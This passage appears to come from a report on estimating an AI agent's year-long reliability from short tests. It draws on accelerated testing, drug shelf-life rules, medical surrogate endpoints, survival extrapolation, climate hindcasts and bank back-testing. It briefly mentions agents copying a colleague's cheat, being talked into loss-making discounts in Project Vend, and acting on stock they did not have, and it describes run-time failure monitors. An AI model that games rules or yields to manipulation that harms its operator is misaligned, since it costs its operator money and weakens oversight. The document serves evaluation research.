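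Suppose the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts (eV), customers use the product at 25 °C and engineers test it at 85 °C. Then Ea/k is about 8,120 and the difference between the reciprocals of the two temperatures, in kelvin, is 0.000562. Their product is 4.56, and exp(4.56) is about 96. A 1,000-hour test therefore represents about 96,000 hours of use, or 11 years.

The result is very sensitive to the activation energy. At 0.6 eV the factor is 50, and at 0.8 eV it is 184, so the same 1,000 hours could represent anywhere from 6 to 21 years. Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at two high temperatures. If the product lasts 9.8 times as long at 85 °C as at 125 °C, the formula gives 0.7 eV. But on the scale of 1/T, the step from 85 °C to 25 °C is twice as long as the step between the two test temperatures, so any error in the ratio is squared. A ratio 20% too high gives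 a factor 44% too high.

### How a medicine gets its shelf life

Drug companies often want to sell a medicine with a two-year shelf life when they have only one year of data. *Stability Testing of New Drug Substances and Products* (2003), a guideline from ICH (now the International Council for Harmonisation), describes the tests that regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States expect. The company keeps at least three batches in long-term storage, usually at 25 °C and 60% relative humidity, and needs 12 months of results when it applies for approval. It also keeps samples at 40 °C and 75% humidity for six months. If these samples change significantly, it tests others at 30 °C and 65% humidity.

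For a finished medicine, a significant change is a 5% change in the measured amount of the active ingredient, a breakdown product above its limit, or a failure to meet the standards for potency, appearance, physical properties, acidity or dissolution.

With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, six months at 40 °C would correspond to about 22 months at 25 °C. The guidelines base the shelf life on the long-term measurements rather than on this conversion. The company fits a line to those measurements and finds the time at which the 95% confidence limit for the average crosses the acceptance limit. A medicine that loses 0.2 percentage points of strength a month would fall from 100% to a limit of 95% after 25 months, and the confidence limit would reach 95% sooner. The accelerated samples only determine how far the company may extrapolate beyond the long-term data.

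ICH's *Evaluation for Stability Data* (2003) gives the maximum extensions for medicines kept at room temperature. The last column applies them to a company with 12 months of long-term data.

| Test results | Longest shelf life | With 12 months of data |
|---|---|---|
| No significant change at 40 °C, and either almost no change or variation in the data or a statistical analysis with supporting data | Twice the observed period, at most 12 months beyond it | 24 months |
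| No significant change at 40 °C, but some change or variation and no statistical analysis | One and a half times, at most 6 months beyond | 18 months |
| Significant change at 40 °C but not at 30 °C, with a statistical analysis | One and a half times, at most 6 months beyond | 18 months |
| Significant change at 40 °C but not at 30 °C, without a statistical analysis | 3 months beyond | 15 months |
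| Significant change at 30 °C | The observed period or less | 12 months or less |

Every row except the first and last also requires supporting data, such as results from a closely related formula. The rules are stricter for refrigerated medicines, and the shelf life of frozen ones must be based on long-term data alone.

ICH caps extrapolation even when the line fits well, because measurements can check the line only within the observed period. The company therefore has to keep testing and confirm the extrapolated shelf life when the data arrive.

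If the most generous of these rules applied to the agent in the running example, a steady 30-day test would support 60 days in total, which leaves 30 days of deployment after the test, but the operator wants 365. Chemists understand how most drugs break down much better than anyone understands how agents change, so it is hard to see why an agent should get a longer extension.

ICH has since merged its stability guidelines into a single document. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports that ICH published the final version on 26 November 2026, with several changes from the April 2025 draft, and that regulators can now implement it. The draft, ICH's *Stability Studies for Drug Substances and Drug Products*, kept limited extrapolation for synthetic chemicals. It described rules based on accelerated samples as unsuitable for biological medicines, because these medicines differ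 too much in structure and in how they degrade. As a second route, it let companies use more elaborate models to predict beyond their data.

Ermer (2025), in *The Draft ICH Q1 Guideline*, complained that the draft was inconsistent about how far such models could replace long-term studies. Ermer also asked how much change counts as "little", since the longest extension depends on it. Similar rules for agents would need to define this with a number for each kind of failure. Agents are also more like biological medicines than simple chemicals, because they can get worse in several ways, such as losing a rule, confusing two customers or copying a colleague's cheat, and these may not all speed up together.

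### How a stress can mislead

Stress can cause failures that would never happen in normal use. A suppository that is supposed to melt at 37 °C will soften in a test at 40 °C, so ICH does not count softening as a significant change. A tester who did would reject a good product.

Approving a bad product is more dangerous than rejecting a good one. Meeker and Escobar (1998), in *Pitfalls of Accelerated Testing*, warn that a type of failure that dominates under stress can hide another that dominates in use. For example, if a device can fail because a seal hardens or because a contact corrodes, and heat speeds up hardening much more than corrosion, a hot test may show mostly seal failures even when corrosion causes most failures in use.

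| Failure | Activation energy | Typical life at 85 °C | Typical life at 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal hardens | 1.0 eV | 1,000 hours | 77 years |
| Contact corrodes | 0.3 eV | 10,000 hours | 8 years |

Every device in the test fails because of its seal, long before any contact corrodes. The engineers apply the correct factor for seals, about 680, and predict a life of 77 years, but customers' devices fail after about eight. More test devices would not reveal the mistake, because their seals would fail first too.

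A stress can also slow down the failure that matters. Meeker and Escobar describe a heated test of circuit packs that predicted few failures in service. Many packs then failed from corrosion, which needs moisture, and the heat had lowered the humidity in the test. They also warn about products that age on several time scales at once. A car engine wears with the miles it runs, the number of cold starts and the age of its rubber parts. Running it day and night adds miles quickly, but the engine rarely starts cold and its rubber is only a few weeks old.

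### Simulated months for an agent

A tester can control how quickly things happen to an agent, for example by simulating the calendar. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a simulated vending-machine business to run. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Its actions move a simulated clock forward, and it can skip to the next day when it has nothing to do. A later version covers a simulated year.

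Even the better models had runs that went badly wrong. Some agents assumed that an order had arrived because its delivery date had come, and then acted on stock they did not have. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up. If a full context window does not cause the failures, a tester who wants to use the simulation as an accelerated test cannot speed them up in a controlled way by filling the window faster.

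A tester can also generate the agent's past with a program, as Zhu and colleagues did for their ageing benchmark. A history of 200 sessions is about 444,000 tokens, and an agent can work through it without waiting for real customers. The same settings always produce the same history, and a tester can change one setting at a time, such as the number of competing facts or the number of times a fact changes.

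These settings also allow a denser memory load, which is the closest equivalent to a higher temperature. If a real customer changes address once a year, the generator can produce twelve changes in a month. Zhu and colleagues used such settings to find which kinds of pressure make an agent's memory fail. Neither they nor Backlund and Petersson ran the same agent through the same events at the pace of real service, so neither study gives an acceleration factor.

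Measuring the effect of compressing time would require testing the same model, memory system and requests at both paces. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) came close to a real-time counterpart of the original *Vending-Bench* simulation. A Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold some goods at a loss. The simulated customers in *Vending-Bench* bought according to a formula and could not bargain, so the simulation could not have shown at any speed that the model could be talked into discounts. The shop also differed from the simulation in its goods, suppliers and tools, so comparing the two projects does not isolate the effect of compressing time.

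Compressed time can mislead in the same ways as heat. A very dense history may surround every fact with competing ones and produce errors that a real agent would never make, because its software would have tidied the notes overnight. Compression may also hide failures that appear only after idle time. In real service, logins expire, scheduled jobs rewrite files, and customers reply after three weeks without repeating what they asked for. A simulation that skips from one message to the next includes none of this unless its designers add it. Similarly, a short test for the fault in the Boeing 787's generators, where a counter overflowed after 248 days, would have had to run that counter faster or start it close to its limit. Changing the date in a cockpit display would not have revealed the fault.

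### When a faster test is enough

Some systems are slow only because they spend most of their time waiting for input. Butler and Finelli, whose main result was that ultra-reliable aircraft software would take over a million years to test, worked out how much this waiting matters. Let K be the number of inputs per unit of operating time, R the time needed to test one input, t the length of a mission and P the permitted probability of failure on it. The expected time until the first failure in the test is then approximately

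D = R × K × t / P.

K × t is the number of inputs in a mission. A system that receives fewer inputs can have a higher probability of failure on each one and still meet its target, so a tester needs fewer trials. The table uses their aircraft requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, and assumes every input takes a tenth of a second to test.

| Inputs in real operation | Expected test time |
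|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli call these figures optimistic. The system's job determines K, so a tester cannot choose it, and a flight computer needs at least about ten inputs a second. Slower systems also tend to do more work on each input, so R rises as K falls. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it.

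Faster testing did not make their extrapolation from repairs practical either. For a system with one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than real time, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take 42 years. Their estimates for the other five programs in the same data ranged from 19 to 66 years.

A six-week customer dispute is a slow system in their sense. Suppose the agent works on it for one hour in total and spends the rest of the time waiting for replies. With simulated customers who answer at once, the test runs about 1,000 times faster than the real dispute. By the rule of three, 3,000 disputes without a violation would support a limit of one violation per 1,000 disputes, and ten copies of the agent could complete them in under two weeks. But if a person needs half an hour to check each transcript, checking them all takes 1,500 hours, or about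 190 working days. The operator would need a team of reviewers, or an automated judge good enough to replace them.

Parallel copies help less if every case changes the notes that the next one uses. If the agent needs ten seconds per case and has to handle the year's 365,000 cases in order, the test will take 42 days, no matter how many computers the operator has. The acceleration factor is then less than nine, and the test does not fit into the 30 days.

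### What could replace the Arrhenius law

The Arrhenius law connects a stress that engineers can control to the speed of one process, and has a physical explanation that gives them some reason to trust it outside the range they tested. For an agent, the simplest substitute is a count of the events that cause a particular kind of decline. Let N be the number of such events so far, and suppose that the violation rate depends on N alone:

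p = g(N).

If events arrive d times as fast in the test as in service, the agent's state on day t of the test matches its state on day d × t of service. The acceleration factor is then d, regardless of the shape of g.

Which events to count depends on the mechanism. If rules disappear from summaries, a tester would count summaries, and could speed up the process with longer conversations. If facts change, the tester would count versions. The search-based memory in the ageing benchmark failed once the versions outnumbered the passages that a search returned. If a search returns 12 passages and a customer's instructions change once a month, the failures should begin after about a year, and a test with 13 changes in a month could reveal them. This prediction deserves more trust than a curve fitted to falling accuracy because it is based on an explanation of the failure.

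The assumption that only N matters can be wrong. Twelve changes of address in a month may all fall into the same summary, while twelve in a year may be spread over a hundred summaries. The violation rate then depends on the number of both versions and summaries, and speeding up only one creates a combination that never occurs in service. Speeding up both by the same factor would help, but the tester can do this only for processes they have thought of.

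An operator can check part of the assumption during the test month by running one copy at the normal pace and others at four and twelve times that pace. If the conversion is right, the first 7.5 days of the fourfold test and the first 2.5 days of the twelvefold test should show the same pattern of errors as the whole month at normal pace. The two faster tests should also agree with each other up to the equivalent of 120 days. Serious violations are too rare to compare, so the operator would have to use more common errors, such as forgotten instructions or confused customers. Any disagreement would show that the pace changes the agent's behaviour, and the operator could not then use the faster tests to predict its behaviour over the year.

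Agreement would still be weaker evidence than it looks. Only the twelvefold test has any data from day 120 to day 360, and all three tests would miss a process that depends on real time. One such process is fraudsters telling each other what the agent will refund. The operator can hire people to look for ways to trick the agent during the test, but nobody knows how many months of ordinary customer use a week of hired attacks is equivalent to.

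## Early measurements that stand in for late outcomes

An operator who cannot compress an agent's year of operation into a shorter test may still be able to measure something in the first month that predicts how the year will go. Forgotten instructions, unlike serious violations, are common enough to count in a month. If agents that forget many instructions early on usually commit many violations later, the operator could use the early count to choose between two memory systems. The count would then be a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. Cancer researchers use a surrogate when they judge a drug by whether tumours shrink, because deaths take years to observe. Surrogates can also lead to the wrong conclusion, as one did in a famous medical case.

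### Heart drugs that passed the early test

After a heart attack, people who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Researchers started the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to find out whether suppressing these beats with drugs saves lives. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), they had recruited 2,309 patients by March 1989, and one of three drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. They randomly assigned these 1,727 to a drug or a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already responded well by the early measure.

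Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The death rate was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%).

The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), attributes 43 of the deaths on the drugs to irregular heartbeats, compared with 16 on placebo. The drugs had therefore increased deaths from the problem they seemed to control. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks that patients survived were equally common in both groups, so tracking them would have given no warning. The researchers could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

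### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice defined what a surrogate has to do. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and h(t) the hazard rate of the late outcome. The main condition is

h(t | S, Z) = h(t | S).

Once we know the surrogate, the treatment must give no further information about the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, so h(t | S) must differ from h(t).

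A correlation between extra heartbeats and death satisfies only the requirement that the surrogate predict the outcome. The main condition is that patients with equally regular heartbeats face the same risk of death whether or not they take the drug. In the trial their risks differed, so the drugs must also have affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats did not measure.

Memory tests for agents can fail in the same way. In the ageing benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, four memory systems running on Claude Haiku 5.5 had similar scores at session 8 but very different scores by session 50. The treatment here is the memory system, so the early score missed most of the treatment's effect.

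A treatment can violate the condition even if it acts only through the surrogate. Zihao Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives an example with a hidden factor U that affects both the surrogate and the late outcome Y:

S = Z + U and Y = S + U.

Suppose S is the number of forgotten instructions, Y the number of late violations, and U the difficulty of the customers' requests. In old records without the treatment, Z is 0, so S equals U and Y equals 2S. A change that adds one forgotten instruction adds only one violation, but an analyst relying on these records would predict two, because difficult requests had increased both S and Y.

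*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out that a measurement can also meet it for one treatment and fail it for another. So an operator who shows that forgotten instructions are a good surrogate for comparing memory systems would have to check again before using them to compare language models.

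### Combining several early measures

A single early measure is unlikely to capture every way a treatment affects the outcome, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several. Its example is a company that judges advertisements by clicks. If the company's past advertisements were informative, people who clicked probably also bought more often. A clickbait advertisement would raise clicks without raising sales, so the company would overestimate its effect. Measuring time spent on the website as well would reduce this error.

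The method needs two sets of data. The old set contains early measures S and late outcomes Y, but need not record who received the treatment. The analyst uses it to estimate the average late outcome for each combination of early measures:

μ(s) = E[Y | S = s].

This prediction is the surrogate index. The new set comes from an experiment that has early measures but no late outcomes yet. The analyst calculates μ(S) for every participant, and the estimated effect is

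average of μ(S) in the treated group − average of μ(S) in the control group.

Suppose that in past deployments, each extra forgotten instruction per 1,000 cases was associated with two more violations a year, and each extra mix-up between customers per 1,000 cases with five more. In a month-long experiment, a new memory system reduces forgotten instructions by six per 1,000 cases but adds one mix-up per 1,000. The predicted effect is 2 × (−6) + 5 × 1 = −7, or seven fewer violations a year.

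This estimate is correct only if the experiment assigns the treatment at random, or in a way that the analyst can adjust for, and the early measures together meet Prentice's condition. Athey and colleagues also state an assumption that earlier work had usually left implicit. They call it comparability, and it requires the link between early measures and late outcomes to be the same in the old data as in the new experiment. The analyst cannot test these assumptions with the two data sets alone, because one lacks the treatment and the other lacks the outcome. If comparability holds and the treatment can change the late outcome by at most c among participants with the same early measures, the error in the estimate is also at most c.

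### Nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a 1980s job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, using nine years of data from four sites. At one site, Riverside, they set aside the late outcomes of 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. They used data on 13,725 people at the other three sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted employment over all nine years.

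In Riverside, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The surrogate index came close to this figure using only the first six quarters of data, and its standard error was 35% smaller. The estimate can be more precise because predicted outcomes vary less than real ones, but the extra precision is useful only if the assumptions hold.

The result is impressive because the sites were different. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the others put more emphasis on training. The programme's effect also faded over the years, so anyone who assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated the long-term effect. However, the late outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, so the six early quarters made up a sixth of what they were supposed to predict. Athey and colleagues also chose six quarters after comparing the estimates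 with the known answer. They propose building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, which would show whether six quarters are enough for other programmes.

The assumptions can fail badly enough to ruin an estimate without anyone noticing. Zihao Chen used data on 64,000 customers from an email marketing experiment, with early website activity as the surrogate for purchases. The surrogate index was off by about 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check for such problems flagged one in 11% of trials. In a data set of 14 million users, the check did detect the problem, but the bias remained, since more data only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

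Chen recommends a safer method, which corrects the predictions with late outcomes already observed for a random part of the sample. For an agent, this would mean waiting until some copies had finished their year. The method is also less reliable for rare outcomes. In a sample of 30,000 users with few purchases, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time, and serious violations are likely to be rarer than purchases.

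### Curves that agree during the trial and differ after it

Another way to use early data is to fit a curve to the outcome itself and extend it. Health economists do this routinely, because a new cancer drug's value depends on how long patients live, and most trials end while many are still alive. In recent cancer appraisals, NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, extrapolated an average of 2.9 years of evidence to 25.2 years, according to *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data*. That horizon is almost nine times the length of the evidence, not far from the factor of twelve in the running example.

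Different curves can fit the same trial data well but give different predictions for the period after the trial ends. Latimer and Adler (2022), in *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival*, fitted six standard models to one simulated trial. All six appeared to fit, but their estimates of average survival on the new treatment ranged from 276 to 516 days. The estimated benefit over the old treatment ranged from 61 to 182 days.

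Bullement, Willis and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of survival extrapolation in immuno-oncology using multiple pre-planned data cuts*, compared such predictions with later results from a trial of the drug avelumab in 88 patients with a rare skin cancer. The table shows three models fitted when every surviving patient had been in the trial for at least 12 months. AIC is a standard score of model fit that penalises complexity, and lower is better.

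| Model | AIC | Alive at 12 months | Alive at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 377.7 | 51.5% | 21.9% |
| Log-logistic | 379.3 | 51.1% | 20.6% |
| Flexible curve (spline) | 379.3 | 51.0% | 25.5% |
| Observed | – | 51.8% | 32.1% |

By a common rule of thumb, AIC differences of up to two points give little reason to prefer one model over another. All three models matched survival at 12 months to within a percentage point, but underestimated it at 36 months by 6.6 to 11.5 points, or about six to ten patients. The model with the best AIC did not give the best forecast. Because all three predictions were too low, an analyst who treated the spread between models as the margin of error would have been too confident. The models failed to predict the fall in the risk of death among long-term survivors because the early data contained too little of that period.

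The same can happen with an agent's errors. Suppose forgotten instructions rise from 10 to 13 per 1,000 cases during the test month. A straight line, an exponential curve and a curve that levels off with a time constant of 60 days can all fit both values. On day 15 they give 11.5, 11.4 and 11.7, which differ by far less than a day's count varies at random. On day 395 they give about 50, 316 and 18.

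In *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 14*, which advises analysts on such choices, Latimer (2011) warns that measures of fit don't show whether a model suits the period after the trial. A model must fit the data and give a plausible extrapolation. Latimer recommends judging plausibility against longer trials of similar patients, disease registries, biological knowledge and expert opinion. If a registry shows that 10% of patients survive for five years, a model that predicts 0% or 40% is suspect. Such records usually exist only for the old treatment, so analysts also need to justify their assumption about how long the new treatment's benefit will last and test alternatives.

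Even more flexible curves need outside evidence. Latimer and Adler note that common flexible models revert to a standard shape beyond the data, so they cannot predict a later turning point by themselves. *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment* found in simulations that a typical trial can be too short for reliable extrapolation even if the analyst picks the correct type of curve. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains how to obtain and report experts' judgements, including their uncertainty, when long-term data are lacking. An agent that has been on the market for a month has no registry of long-term data, and few experts have watched anything similar run for a year.

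### What a surrogate for agents would need

To learn how early measures relate to late outcomes, researchers need many completed deployments with records of both. The 365,000 cases in one year-long deployment provide only one pair of early and late values. If ten deployments showed a correlation of 0.6 between forgotten instructions in the first month and violations over the year, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89. With fifty deployments, it would still run from about 0.39 to 0.75.

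Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that test changes to AI products offline before releasing them. A company that wants to skip the live experiment must know whether changes that improve the test score also improve results for users. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Even if it holds for every change separately, a higher score may go with better results after one change and worse results after another. The company therefore has to compare effects across many past changes.

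In Schultzberg's main example, effects on the test score explain 60% of the variation in effects on users. Even if the company knew this relationship exactly, a rule that limits the risk of a wrong decision to 10% would approve 14% of changes, reject 6% and send the other 80% to a live experiment.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 changes to news headlines. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. After correction for noise, changes in the rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in clicks, so under the rule every headline had to go to a live experiment. The link may have been weak because clarity and appeal are different. Both measurements were already fairly precise, so better measurement would not have fixed the problem.

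Mixing different kinds of change can create a false link between test and outcome. Schultzberg constructs two groups with no relationship between test and outcome within either group, but in the combined data the test seems to explain 81% of the variation in the outcome. This could easily happen with agents. If newer models forget fewer instructions and also commit fewer violations, forgetting and violations will be correlated across generations, even if forgetting doesn't predict violations among agents built on the same model.

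The link also has to hold for new models, because developers replace models faster than year-long records can accumulate. In the ageing benchmark, keeping the whole history in the prompt worked well at first for both GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 5.5, but only GPT-4o mini's accuracy later collapsed. An analyst who learned the link from GPT-4o mini would have wrongly predicted a collapse for Claude Haiku 5.5.

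A surrogate based on a known cause of failure may transfer better to a new model. For example, if the software cuts off the end of a summary that grows too long, a fact's closeness to the end could warn that it will be lost. Because the software makes the cut, this warning sign could remain useful after a change of model, although it would predict only that kind of failure.

If a company approves and rejects changes on test scores alone, it stops measuring their real effects and cannot tell if the scores become worse at predicting them. Schultzberg recommends continuing to run live experiments on a random share of the changes that pass.

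### Predicting failure from the start of a run

Researchers have begun to use an agent's early steps to predict how its task will end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five open-weight models on difficult research questions, with up to 80 tool calls per run. At each step, they recorded the agent's stated confidence and several measures of uncertainty based on its word probabilities. They scored each signal by the chance that it would rank a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

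At the end of a run, the agent's stated confidence scored 0.85 on average. No signal scored above 0.60 halfway through a run, and none reached 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Combining several signals did not help. Li and colleagues suggest that agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their early confidence is about a line they later abandon. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence became more informative after the last switch.

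These results concern the agent's uncertainty, and other parts of the log may be more useful. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains a monitor on recorded runs, labelled only as successes or failures, to give warnings while a run is in progress. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) also uses the first serious error that the agent never corrects to separate early stages that are still sound from those already leading to failure. A warning after that error detects a failure that has already begun. For a stability claim, however, the operator wants to know in the first month how many such errors will occur in later months.

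These studies all predict how a single task will end. *Emergence World* comes closer to a long deployment. The crime curves of its five simulated towns separated within the first week, but five towns are too few to establish a link between early measurements and late outcomes.

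## Hindcasting and back-testing in other sciences

To test whether early data can predict late outcomes, a forecaster needs many cases where both are known. Climate scientists, banks and investors have long records of such cases and use them to check their methods. In a back-test, the forecaster applies a method to a past period without letting it use the outcome, then compares the forecast with what happened. Climate and earth scientists call a model run over a past period a hindcast. OpenAI used a similar approach in a replay study to test forecasts about AI behaviour.

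### Forecasting from a past date

Rolling-origin evaluation tests a forecasting method on past data. The analyst picks a past date, called the origin, and uses the method to forecast what came next from only the data up to that date. The analyst compares this forecast with the outcome and with a naive forecast, usually that nothing will change, then moves the origin forward and repeats the process.

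For an agent, the naive forecast is that the violation rate during the test will continue all year. A more elaborate method is useful only if it is more accurate than this forecast.

Suppose the operator in the running example has two years of monthly records from an older agent, showing how many instructions it forgot per 1,000 cases. Starting from the end of the first month, an analyst forecasts each of the next twelve months, then repeats this from the end of the second month, and so on until the records run out. This produces 210 forecasts, including 23 for one month ahead but only 12 for twelve months ahead.

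The analyst should report the errors separately for each distance, because forecasts usually get worse as the distance grows. If the number of forgotten instructions randomly rises or falls by about one each month, the no-change forecast has a typical error of 1 after one month and 3.5 after twelve. Pooling all 210 errors gives about 2.4, almost a third less than the twelve-month error. If the number instead rises by one every month, the twelve-month error is 12.

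Long-range forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The twelve-month forecasts from the first and second origins share eleven months of events, so they tend to be wrong together. After the first month, the two years of records contain only one complete year and most of another.

Moving the origin forward also changes what is being predicted. A forecast from month 10 is about an agent that already has ten months of notes, but the operator wants to predict a new agent's first year. Testing a first-year forecast requires records from many deployments, each with its origin at the end of the first month.

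### Seventeen climate projections

Old climate papers suit back-testing because nobody can now adjust their forecasts. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature with later observations. Fourteen came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Each comparison ran from the year of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner.

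Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed. Four predicted too much warming and three too little.

They also scored each projection against a forecast of no change. In essence, the score is

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of the no-change forecast).

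The climate projections scored 0.69 on average, where 1 is a perfect projection and a score below 0 is worse than assuming no change. The early projections are especially impressive because in the 1970s there was little evidence of warming and scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extending the recent trend would have led to a forecast of further cooling.

A climate projection can fail because the model gets the physics wrong, or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues divided the change in temperature by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. They expressed the result as the warming implied by a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

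implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing).

By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, including five that had failed on temperature alone. One projection that had passed on temperature alone now failed.

The most famous case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. The scenario they considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. But it assumed that forcing would rise 27% faster than it did, mainly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). The model's warming per unit of forcing was therefore only about 21% too high (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Accounting for the forcing error raises the projection's skill score from 0.48 to 0.79.

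The correction works less well when the assumed inputs are very different from the real ones. Another of the 1988 scenarios, in which forcing hardly changes after 2000, fails the corrected test, although two scenarios from the same model pass. The ratio assumes that temperature follows forcing closely, but the oceans delay the response.

An operator could separate the two kinds of error in the same way. Suppose a forecast of 20 violations in a year assumes 10,000 refund disputes, but the agent handles 15,000 and commits 36 violations. Rerunning the forecast with the actual number of disputes gives 30 violations. The wrong dispute count therefore accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the underestimate, and the model of the agent's behaviour for a factor of 1.2.

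This shows the operator what to improve, but customers still suffer 36 violations. Climate modellers can reasonably leave predicting emissions to others, but an operator who makes a stability claim must either state the number and kinds of cases as a condition of the claim or forecast them.

### What a match with the past can prove

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that a match with past observations can confirm a model but never verify it. They were concerned about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which developers used to argue that waste sites would stay safe in the long term.

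Part of their argument is simple logic. If someone promises to stay at home and work on a paper if it rains, finding them at home with the paper does not prove that it is raining. Likewise, a correct model should match the record, but a model that matches the record may still be wrong. Several different models can match equally well, and two errors in the same model can cancel out unnoticed.

Some climate projections from the 1970s contained errors that cancelled out. In these models, the atmosphere adjusted to new forcing at once, which ignores the heat the oceans absorb and makes warming too fast. The models also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which makes forcing too low. A back-test on temperature alone would have ranked one projection from 1970 among the best, with a skill score of 0.91, but its score for warming per unit of forcing is only 0.41.

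Oreskes and colleagues give two further reasons why a model that fits the past may fail later. A small error in the inputs may have no visible effect over the period of the record but a large effect over a much longer one, and conditions may change. Both reasons apply to an agent that runs for twelve times as long as its test. For instance, the three curves for forgotten instructions in the previous section agreed during the test month but gave very different values for day 395.

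The logical point applies to every scientific claim, so it can't be a reason to ignore back-tests. Oreskes and colleagues accept that a model becomes more probable as the confirming observations grow in number and variety. That is enough for a stability claim with a stated confidence. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, argues that the success of past projections should raise confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". The corrected comparison supports this because it tests the link between forcing and warming as well as the final temperature. But it covers only the global average temperature, so it is weak evidence of how well the same models predict other things, such as local rainfall.

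A more practical problem is that modellers often adjust a model until it reproduces the past. To guard against this, some hydrologists divide the record in two, tune the model on the first part and test it on the second. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model almost always needs more adjustment at the second step. The second part then becomes tuning data too, leaving no data for the test.

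Hausfather and colleagues mention the same weakness in climate hindcasts, which are not always independent of model tuning. They avoid it in their own comparison by using only the years after each projection appeared.

### A 99% loss limit over 250 days

Regulators require banks to back-test their risk models. Each day, a bank calculates its value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), an international standard for bank supervisors, the bank counts its exceptions, the days in the past year on which it lost more than that day's value-at-risk.

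A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone (now called amber), and ten or more in the red zone. The table follows from the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

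| Share of days the limit really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model therefore falls outside the green zone about one year in nine. A model whose limit fails twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of falling inside it. Any single cut-off would reject many good models or accept many bad ones, so the Committee uses the amber zone for results that could come from either. A bank in that zone can present further evidence about its model.

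The result affects how much capital the bank must hold, because supervisors multiply its risk measure by a factor that depends on the number of exceptions. The Basel Committee's current rules, *Internal models approach*, raise this factor from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red zone.

Two details of these rules would also suit an agent. If a bank cannot calculate its result or its limit for some day, that day counts as an exception. An operator could count every missing transcript as a violation. Banks must also count exceptions twice, once using their actual results and once using the results they would have had if their positions had stayed the same overnight, and the higher count applies. Comparing the two counts helps show whether the model was wrong or the bank's positions had changed, much as the climate study separated physics from emissions.

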